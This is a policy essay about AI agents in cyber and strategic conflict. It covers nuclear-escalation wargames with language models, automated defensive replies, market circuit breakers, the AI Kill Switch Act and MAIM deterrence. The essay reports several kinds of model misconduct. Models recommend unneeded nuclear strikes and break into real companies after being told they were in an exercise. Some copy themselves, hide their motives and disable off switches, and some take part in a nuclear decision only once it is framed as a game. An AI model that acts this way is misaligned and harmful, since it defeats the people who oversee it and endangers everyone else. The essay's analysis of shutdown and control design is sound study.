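Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a game. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, and launching guaranteed victory at no risk. In a version where the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40% of 30 runs when the prompt was in English, and in none when it was in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

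In a further test with the English prompt, adding an instruction to do all the reasoning in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%. The same instruction with "Japanese" instead gave 37%. This result is more worrying for anyone who builds a defence program, because an engineer might add the English instruction just to make the logs easier to read.

The country a model advises also affects its answers. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Changing the answer to an identical question is harder to defend. Across five runs, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear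 one in others.

Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer would make a program more predictable, but perhaps no safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also chose nuclear use most often.

It isn't clear that newer models are more restrained than those of 2024. The newer models plan further ahead and deceive more skilfully. In Payne's games, Claude mostly did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once the stakes were high. However, none of these studies tested old and new models on the same game, and none included models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra.

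### Why a game may not predict deployment

Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They took part only after he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A fixed list of options can also distort the result. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models picked it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. A model in use also has its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which might change what it does.

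All this could mean that a model would be more careful when deployed than it is in a game, though it may not be if it mistakes the real world for a game. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 had been told that they were in an exercise, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 discounted evidence to the contrary.

The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how often a deployed model would escalate. They provide better evidence that nobody can currently predict this, which is nearly as serious a problem as a known tendency to escalate when deciding what machines may do without a person. A low rate of drastic choices may be tolerable in an adviser that a minister consults twice a year, but a defence program that decides once a minute would take about 14 drastic actions a day if 1% of its 1,440 daily decisions were drastic.

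Language models can still be used in defence. Hugging Face's model sorted alerts and rebuilt a timeline, tasks where a mistake meant some lost time for an analyst. A model can also propose a reply for a person to consider, or pick from a short list on which even the worst choice does little harm. When a model picks from a list, safety depends on the options it contains, so they need more thought than the model does.

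### Sorting replies by reach and reversibility

The decision to automate a reply should depend mainly on whether the defender can undo it and whether it affects anything the defender doesn't own.

| Reply | What it affects | Can the defender undo it? | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log more and save evidence | The defender's own records | Nothing to undo | Storage costs, some loss of privacy | The program |
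| Isolate a machine or account | The defender's own service | Yes, by reconnecting it | A partial outage | The program for small parts, a person for the whole service |
| Block an outside address or customer | Access to the defender's service | Yes, by lifting the block | An honest customer loses access for a while | The program, with a time limit |
| Deceive with decoys or false data | The intruder, and anyone else who copies the material | Only until someone copies it | False information spreads to strangers | A person, except for decoys inside a private network |
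| Disable a machine elsewhere | Someone else's property | Often not | An attack on an innocent party | A person with legal authority, every time |

Logging is the obvious thing to automate, and the evidence it saves makes every later decision easier. Isolating a single machine is nearly as safe. But an attacker who learns which signs make Marlow's program disconnect its own servers can cause an outage by faking them. If the program may isolate all of its servers without asking a person, the attacker could take them all offline this way, whereas a limit of 2% would keep the damage small.

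The harm from mistaken blocks depends mostly on how long they last. Suppose Marlow's service has 10,000 honest visitors a day and its program wrongly blocks 1% of them, or 100 people a day. If each block lasts an hour, most of them will come back. If the blocks are permanent, Marlow will have shut out about 3,000 customers within a month, and probably won't know it.

Deception is hard to classify because its reach depends on where the false material is. A decoy file in a private directory reaches only people who shouldn't be there. Marlow's false product pages were on the open web, where many others besides Teller's crawler could read them. Taking the pages down on Monday would not delete copies made on Saturday.

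### Why other people's machines are different

Marlow may disconnect its own servers without anyone's consent. Breaking into Teller's without government authorisation is generally a crime in the United States, and a program cannot get that authorisation in the second before it acts. The machine it breaks into may also belong to another victim, as it would have in the Hugging Face case.

States have more freedom, but Csernatoni and Pawlak note that a state remains legally responsible for the cyber operations it deploys, even when an agent picks its own targets or exceeds its original orders. The EU's position is that the laws of war apply to cyber operations in an armed conflict, and to those with effects comparable to a conventional attack. Whoever launches such an operation must distinguish military targets from civilian ones, keep the harm proportionate and take precautions. Someone has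 to make those judgements before the agent starts, because there may be no time once it is running.

The other difference is in loop gain. A reply that stays inside Marlow's network does no damage to Teller, so it gives Teller's program very little to respond to. If Marlow's program may take only such actions on its own, the automatic part of the exchange has a gain near zero, however strongly Teller's program is set to respond. Marlow's managers may still decide to retaliate, and the gain may then exceed 1, but each round will take at least as long as a meeting. An automatic system for striking back, such as the MonsterMind programme that Snowden described, lacks this protection.

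A few responses confined to one's own systems still hurt the rival. If Teller's business depends on access to Marlow's service, a sudden block might look like an attack, so Marlow would do well to tell Teller the reason for the block and when it will end.

### How markets stop their own machines

Stock exchanges have used automatic halts, often called circuit breakers, for decades. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause stopped the fall of the E-Mini. It began when the exchange's computers calculated that the next trades would move the price too far in one jump. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel offers, but no trades went through. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program, and the pause gave buyers enough time to return.

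Many firms had also installed their own shut-offs, which made the crash in individual shares worse because each firm that withdrew left fewer buyers for the rest. A halt by the exchange applies to every firm at once, so none falls behind by waiting.

US regulators then extended the exchange-wide kind. Under the "limit up–limit down" rules, introduced in 2013, each share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Another rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

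### Knight Capital's missing limit

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to an SEC order against the firm the following year, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. The eighth still held an old function, which the new instructions accidentally triggered. That function kept sending out orders without checking whether the customers' orders had already been filled. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

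Knight's staff didn't know what was wrong, and they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail the same way as the eighth. Nobody had rehearsed a shutdown for this situation.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. People were meant to watch the positions on a screen. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. At the average rate over those 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to enforce the limit, though a few lines of code could have done so.

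Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm hadn't designed those emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

### Do halts calm people or hurry them?

The prospect of a trading halt might worsen a fall in prices. If traders expect trading to stop once the market has fallen 7%, those who want to sell may rush to sell at 6% and so trigger the halt. Subrahmanyam worked out the theory of this "magnet effect" in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

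In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on the rule's first day. On the fourth day, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, reopened after the halt, reached the 7% limit almost at once and closed for the day. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, so the case doesn't isolate the rule's effect, but traders rushed to sell after each reopening, as the theory predicts.

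The evidence from individual shares is more mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. They found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, where panic should be strongest.

In the United States, the 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market did not fall as far as the next limit, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, its members had helped run the system they were judging, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts. Still, the contrast with China suggests that the distance between limits matters. After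 the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop Chinese investors from trading for the rest of the day, whereas it took a further fall of six points to trigger the next halt in the United States.

### What carries over to a conflict between AI systems

The most useful idea to borrow is a hard cap on what a program may do. In the model of loop gain, suppose Marlow answers each attack with 1.2 times its strength and Teller answers each reply with 1.25 times its strength, so the gain is 1.5 per round. With no cap, Teller's attack is 58 times its original strength after ten rounds. If Marlow's program can never send a reply stronger than three times the first attack, Teller's attacks level off at 3.75 times the first. Marlow can set this cap alone, without knowing the gain or Teller's rules.

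Limiting the strength of each automatic reply keeps the exchange from growing but doesn't end it. The program's authority to reply also has to expire. Marlow might allow three automatic replies, or six hours of them, after which the program goes back to logging and blocking until a person renews its permission. The program also needs a list of the systems it may touch, because a thousand mild replies to a thousand companies would all stay within the limit on strength.

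Knight's experience suggests putting these limits in software outside the program they restrain. This matters more for an agent than for a trading program, because an agent may try to get around the limits. In *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, Semafor reports that models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. A shutdown that relies on the agent obeying a request to stop is therefore weak, whereas cancelling its passwords and cutting its network connection doesn't require its cooperation. Marlow should also test the shutdown regularly on the live system, to find out what else stops working before the shutdown is needed.

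An agent that has left its owner's network is much harder to recall. Just Security describes small models that an attacker could leave on a hacked system to make decisions without outside guidance. If the victim cuts the connection, the attacker can no longer tell the agent to stop, even after the two sides have made peace. Anyone who deploys one should at least build it to stop unless its owner keeps renewing its permission, though a fault could make that safeguard fail too.

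The magnet effect may carry over as well. A rival who knows that Marlow's program can make only three replies might provoke all three and then begin the real attack, which is a reason to keep the exact numbers private. GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines also suggests that a model told its authority ends at midnight might do something drastic just before then, though nobody seems to have tested this with expiring permissions. A cautious designer would enforce the limit without telling the model about it, and would have the program slow down gradually as it gets close.

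The exchange can stop every trader with one command because every trade goes through its computers, whereas Marlow can halt only itself. If both companies rent machines from the same cloud provider, the provider could slow them both down, and a government could order two companies under its laws to stop. Two states have no such authority above them, so they would have to agree on a halt.

### The cost of pausing alone

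The usual objection to any pause is that the rival won't pause too. How much this matters depends on what stops. If Marlow's program keeps blocking and isolating while a person considers whether to retaliate, Teller gains very little from the delay, because retaliation didn't protect Marlow's servers.

Waiting for a person does more harm when the person has to approve defensive steps. On Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours. A half-hour review would give such an intruder about 3% more time, which is usually acceptable. If nobody reviews the request until after the weekend, the intruder can finish the attack and start another. Keeping someone on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time people, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. A large developer can easily afford that. A small company probably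 can't, so it has more reason to automate blocking and buy help from a shared monitoring service.

Waiting for a person to decide can do harm. A flood of traffic may be too large for Marlow to absorb, and only action at the source will end it. Even then, the hosting company can usually disconnect the source faster and more lawfully than Marlow can attack it. A state at war has a stronger argument for not waiting, because the rival's agents may be disabling systems that its soldiers depend on, and it has no hosting company to ask for help. It might reasonably authorise faster replies against a short list of military targets chosen in advance. It would have to choose those targets carefully, because nobody would check the list again at the moment of use.

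Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee careful decisions, since a duty engineer who gets hundreds of requests a night may stop reading them. Automating the harmless replies helps, because the serious ones that remain are few enough for someone to think about.

### Approval from the top

Just Security proposes that the United States require executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by highly autonomous agents, much as it does now for covert action. Csernatoni and Pawlak call for political approval of high-risk deployments in Europe. Such rules give a named person a reason to question an operation before it begins.

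Approval at the start covers only what the approving official could foresee. An agent that works for three weeks will make thousands of choices that nobody approved, and the official may know little about how it makes them. An authorisation would be more useful if it named the permitted targets, set an end date and listed events after which a person must decide how to proceed, such as the agent entering a network that isn't a permitted target.

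Both papers also recommend that states keep these agents away from nuclear command systems. An agent that strays into such a network by accident could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and the country that owns the network might have only minutes to decide what it was. Existing promises don't cover this. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise, and its badly aimed cyber agent could still frighten another state into a nuclear launch. Just Security adds that states can't rely on technical safeguards alone, because these agents are built to defeat safeguards and other states may want to sabotage them.

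### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its own models were the intruders at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

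The bill's measures are graduated, like a circuit breaker's. For cases where there is credible evidence of danger, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, removing one of its abilities or switching its users to an earlier version. After certain incidents, the department could order the developer to take measures proportionate to the incident. The developer would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

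The incidents the bill covers include interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, a model pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. An agent that sabotages a rival on its operator's instructions would mostly fall outside this list, because the operator intended the sabotage. The bill also wouldn't cover government agencies that run their own cyber agents, because the agencies don't sell access to those agents. It therefore deals with agents that run out of control, and would do little about a deliberate contest between two developers or two states.

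The kill switch bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and that the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that this environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out.

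At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Republican, planned a similar bill in the Senate and that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance.

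The US government has already shut down AI models without such a law. In the summer of 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. This disabled both models for every customer. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of an export law, but the episode suggests that a shutdown order can work when one company runs the model on its own machines. No single company can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, because anyone may be running one.

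### Europe's rules for systems in operation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly according to its use and doesn't treat agents as a separate category. It requires that people who oversee "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, be able to interrupt them. A program that only defends a company's network, like Marlow's, would probably not count as high-risk, so this requirement wouldn't apply to it.

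Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the larger gap comes after a product reaches the market. Certification works for a product that behaves the same way each time. An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and which tools it has, so one that passes an assessment today may act less safely in another setting next month. They want rules for agents in operation that set clear limits on what an agent may do, require its actions to be recorded and its failures reported, and provide a way to suspend it if its behaviour changes. They also suggest letting authorities cut hostile operators off from computing, hosting and payment services, which would work even against an agent whose owner refuses to stop it.

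Continuous monitoring costs money, and a record of everything an agent does inside a company will contain a lot of private correspondence. The rules would also leave out the most dangerous users. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a European government built an agent to disable a rival state's models, the limits on that agent would have to come from elsewhere.

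## Choosing a policy toward a rival state

Two rival states have no authority above them, so the only limits on what their AI agents do to each other are the states' own policies and any agreements they reach. MAIM, the best-known proposal, treats the threat of sabotage as a way to keep the peace. Several critics at RAND, an American research organisation, think the threat is more likely to start a war.

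### Why sabotage might be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals have reason to fear a state's attempt to build one whether it succeeds or fails, because a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them all. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would hardly relax if the United States said it would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

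The argument also assumes that rivals can disrupt an AI project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, AI data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most developers' security is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer that tried to fix these weaknesses quickly might fall behind.

If both assumptions hold, states will sabotage a project that threatens them, and a state that expects sabotage will hesitate to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default because it needs no treaty or announcement. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to reach a similar result, finding that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when two states face each other only once.

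Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, each generation designing the next. They expect states to respond to a threatening project in steps. The escalation ladder starts with spying and goes up through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities unrelated to AI.

Their proposals are meant to make this less dangerous. States would describe the escalation ladder to one another, tie sabotage to specific activities such as recursion, and keep discussing where the red lines are. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people, and agree not to fortify the data centres. Over time, inspections would replace some of the spying.

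MAIM is therefore both a forecast and a proposal. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it first as a forecast of what great powers will do. The distinction matters because Hendrycks and Khoja answer several objections by saying that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and MAIM only manages it. That is a good answer if states would sabotage one another anyway, but if they wouldn't, a government that adopts MAIM creates a new danger.

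It is uncertain whether powerful states would take such aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt these states have the foresight to consider them. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that either the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to this as American ones. Most of MAIM depends on that assumption about China.

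### Red lines that are hard to see

A threat works best when the other side knows what would trigger it, and critics object that MAIM has no clear threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is one, and that deterrence can work even when the threshold is vague. They cite the American power grid, which no rival has taken down. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they haven't said how destructive it would have to be.

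The example is weaker than it looks because nobody knows whether the threat is why the grid still works. Both sides would also recognise a blackout, whereas a laboratory could enter recursion gradually. If AI does 60% of the laboratory's research one month and 75% the next, even its own managers may find it hard to say when the research stopped depending on people.

Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if a recursion proved faster. An earlier line gives more warning, but it also forbids a wider range of ordinary research, so a state has more reason to refuse it.

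Rivals would also have to detect when someone crossed the line. Arnold warns that governments can't observe one another's AI progress well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, worry about premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 20 of a rival's large training runs is really a bid for dominance, and a spy agency raises the alarm for 90% of those and for 10% of the ordinary ones. Only 32% of its alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on each alarm would sabotage about two harmless projects for every dangerous one.

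Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say it would do so in any race, and that MAIM at least includes a call for more transparency. These points are fair, but a mistaken alarm does much less harm to a state that plans to respond by asking questions than to one that plans to respond with sabotage.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Rehman and colleagues object that the deterrence itself is flawed, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, and so may as well try. Suppose the state values success at $10 trillion and the attempt costs $100 billion. If sabotage costs it nothing beyond the money it spent on the attempt, trying makes sense unless the chance of being stopped is above 99%.

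Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the rival. Repeated interventions would show that others are serious and push the rival toward less frightening methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its data centres and refused all talks, it would reveal its intentions.

There is a reasonable case that sabotage delays a rival, but only a weak one that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace, because a rival that keeps going despite repeated delays is in a long covert conflict. Any extra confidence about the rival's intentions that comes from seeing it protect its buildings may also be misplaced, since a state that has just been sabotaged has an ordinary reason to do so.

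The most serious worry is that states will act too quickly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, points out that whoever finishes first could prevent the other side from attacking. This gives the leader a reason to hurry and the other side a reason to strike before it is sure. Rehman and colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an escalation ladder lets states begin with mild steps and see what happens. That helps when there is enough time, but a government that believes it has three weeks left will be tempted to skip the mild steps.

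### The physical rung

Mazarr doubts that the threat at the top of the escalation ladder is believable. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed a large data centre is. Both points can be right, because a single training run may occupy one or a few sites. An attacker might stop that run with a small strike, but stopping the whole programme would mean hitting the other sites too, and probably the chip supply.

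The reported strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026, if successful, could show that such buildings are hard to defend. But they are weak evidence about whether a state would dare to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centre in peacetime, or how long the rival would need to recover.

### Preemption without attribution

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, because a state can't be sure it could retaliate after a cyberattack or even identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong comparison, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas under MAIM states preemptively disrupt a project they see as an imminent threat, whether or not its owner has attacked anyone. They also argue that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state that doesn't know who would carry it out.

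This answers the objection but removes much of what would normally limit a cycle of sabotage. In the earlier model of loop gain, a victim could end an exchange by replying more mildly. Here it can't, because the attacks are not replies. It would have to stop the project and convince everyone that it had stopped.

MAIM doesn't require a sabotaged state to retaliate, but nothing in it prevents retaliation, and a state that doesn't know who attacked it may hit the wrong country. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need in deciding how.

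Anonymous sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication has failed, a state can escalate early to show its rival that the rival has crossed a line. For that to work, the rival has to realise that its run was sabotaged, and preferably know by whom and why. The more the sabotage looks like an ordinary failure, as with fast16, the less it works as a warning. A state that wants to send a signal should probably attack openly or, more easily, say what it objects to.

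A cycle of attacks can arise even without retaliation, when each state acts only on the size of its rival's lead. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Suppose two states, Arden and Brevia, are each willing to be three months behind but no more. Brevia gets four months ahead, so Arden sabotages Brevia's project and sets it back eight months. Arden is now four months ahead, which Brevia won't accept, so Brevia does the same to Arden. If every attack causes an eight-month setback, this can go on indefinitely.

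Arden could have avoided this by setting Brevia back between one and seven months. In practice a saboteur can rarely control the effect that precisely, partly because the victim's engineers may find the problem in a day or not at all. Sabotage in response to recursion, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be safer than sabotage in response to a lead, since only one of the two states may be pursuing recursion. But a state that is falling behind will be tempted to see whatever its rival does as recursion.

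Mazarr also argues that the Cold War was stable because each side could still hit back after a first strike. Under MAIM, by contrast, states are supposed to leave their AI projects vulnerable to a first strike. MAIM may still be the right policy, but the nuclear case gives little reason for confidence in it, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say the argument depends on features particular to AI.

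### Restraint, reassurance and resilience

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress and would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would spy on the other's AI projects and invest enough to keep up. Most importantly, each would make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt, with better security, spare capacity and practice at handling emergencies.

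The plan depends on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to turn into usable power, because new drugs will still need trials and factories will still have to be built. If he is right, no single training run will be decisive, so there is never a good moment for a preventive attack. He accepts that leaders might believe otherwise, and that a single clear threshold could change his conclusion.

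Game theory helps explain why the forecast matters so much. Suppose each round of sabotage gains the attacker 2 points and costs the victim 5, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, both states sabotage and both end up 3 points worse off. If the rivalry may continue, and a state that starts sabotaging faces sabotage in every later round, that state gains 2 points once and then loses 3 points a round. Restraint is then better if the chance of another round is above 40%.

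A government that thinks the next run could settle the contest for good will put the chance of the contest continuing close to zero. That belief, which underlies MAIM, also makes Mazarr's promises hard to keep. The calculation also assumes that the victim notices the sabotage, which is less likely when attacks are covert. In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that grow over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or a loss of control.

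In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put less weight on promises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for the advanced AI that states are racing to build. They think it is dangerous in itself to expect that the first state to build it will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack and to develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, not to win the race or slow it down.

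Rideout has the practical advantage that a state can begin it alone, without trusting anyone. But the rival may see countermeasures to its weapons as weapons themselves. Mazarr recommends spending to "keep up", which has a similar problem, because two states that each want a small margin of safety over the other are in a race.

### The same wall, seen from two sides

The policies conflict most sharply over protection.

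| What a state does | How MAIM's supporters see it | How Mazarr sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Fortifies or hides a data centre | Possible preparation for a bid for dominance | Makes a first strike less tempting |
| Spreads its computing over many sites | Leaves rivals less able to stop a dangerous project | Leaves the state something to work with after an attack |
| Spies on a rival's AI projects | Shows when a project has become a threat | Prevents panic over imagined progress |
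| Prepares to sabotage those projects | Makes the deterrent believable | Undermines a promise not to strike first |

When a state builds a wall, an outside observer can't tell from the wall alone whether the state fears an attack or plans to dominate everyone else. Strategists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's defence makes others less safe, or at least makes them feel less safe.

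The conflict is smaller for ordinary computer security. Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, and better passwords or isolated training code hardly fit that description. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, who want to steal model weights too. Since a commercial model can now break into a well-protected test network for less than $200, developers will have to tighten their security whatever their governments think of MAIM. An above-ground data centre in a known location with excellent computer security might satisfy both camps for a while. But it would also resist covert sabotage, which would leave a rival with only more violent options.

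### A slow training run under each policy

Suppose Brevia is three weeks into a 60-day training run when the run slows by a quarter. The engineers find one sign that is 20 times as likely under sabotage as under an ordinary fault, and Arden is the obvious suspect.

How alarmed Brevia should be depends partly on what Arden has said in the past. If Brevia thought beforehand that 1 such slowdown in 50 was sabotage, the sign raises the probability to 29%. If Arden has announced that it will sabotage threatening projects, Brevia might reasonably start from 1 in 5, and the same sign then raises the probability to 83%. The announcement also makes Arden's denials less believable, so Arden would have more trouble convincing Brevia if the cause were actually a batch of bad chips.

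Under MAIM, if Arden did carry out the attack, it should make sure Brevia understands what Arden objects to. Brevia can then stop the offending research and let inspectors in, or it can tighten its security and continue. If it tightens its security, Arden is likely to conclude that the project is as dangerous as it feared and escalate. Brevia would look just as guilty if nobody had attacked it and it had tightened its security as a precaution.

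Under Mazarr's policy, Brevia restores an earlier checkpoint, moves the work to clean machines and asks Arden about the slowdown. Arden has promised not to interfere, so it has a reputation to protect and a reason to help, perhaps by checking whether criminals on its territory were involved. If Arden is lying, Brevia has lost some time and revealed a little of what it knows. If the attacks continue, the promise becomes worthless, and Brevia will have to decide how to respond without an agreed escalation ladder.

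Rideout would have prepared Brevia to carry on without first knowing the cause. Suppose spare machines and extra checks add 5% to the cost of a run, equivalent to three days of computing, and reduce the loss from a ruined run from 60 days to 5. They are worth adding if more than about 1 run in 18 would otherwise be ruined, whether by sabotage or by accident. But Rideout gives Brevia no way to make the attacks stop, so Brevia could put up with them for years while Arden learned from each attempt.

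For the first few days, Mazarr's policy looks best to me, but only in that its steps harm nobody if the suspicion is wrong. A government that believes in MAIM could take most of the same steps.

MAIM is more useful in the case its supporters care most about, where a rival really is seeking dominance and ignores every question. Neither alternative can stop that rival. They can only help Brevia or Arden cope with the result.

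### Inspection

Every policy works better if states can check what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest verifying where advanced chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

In the first idea, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. This method can show that a chip hasn't left the country, but not what it is computing.

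Checking whether a site has kept to an agreement requires someone to inspect it from the inside, and no developer wants a rival's inspectors reading its code. An AI inspector could in principle examine the records and report only whether the site had complied, but both sides would first have to trust the inspector. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents scored normally on general benchmarks, so a state would have good reason to worry that its rival had tampered with the inspecting model, and testing the model might not settle whether it had.

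The usefulness of inspections depends on how long a recursion takes. Suppose inspectors visit 10 of a country's 100 large data centres each month, chosen at random, and always recognise a violation. If the country is breaking the agreement at one site, they have a 47% chance of finding it within six months and an 85% chance within a year and a half. That might be enough if a recursion takes as long as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. If it takes three weeks, as Abecassis fears it could, the chance of finding the violation in time is at most about 10%, and inspectors would need to be at every large site all the time. They would also miss any site the country hadn't declared.

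### Hotlines and incident notices

A hotline is useful only if someone answers it. Under a 2008 agreement, the US-China military hotline works by a request for a later call between senior officials, and the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune (2023). Sarah Kreps and others have written about such crises in theory, but the practical record is discouraging enough:

Kristen Gunness, a RAND analyst, recalled that the Americans called during an incident in March 2009 and no one answered. Forty-eight hours is about three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over the UK's hardest test network.

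Incident notices would cover a case that hotlines handle badly, in which one state's AI has done something its government didn't intend. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* reports that Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said people would have considered the break-in at Hugging Face cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. In that case, a quick notice from Beijing that the break-in was unintended might have mattered a great deal.

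But OpenAI didn't know for a week that its models were responsible, and a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed. Notices would therefore have to cover suspected incidents, such as a test that may have reached outside systems, as well as confirmed ones. A low threshold for reporting would produce many false alarms, but with a high one, the notice might arrive after the victim had blamed someone. A dishonest state could also use the system to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so a notice should include details the victim can check, such as the addresses and times involved.

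### What the United States and China have agreed

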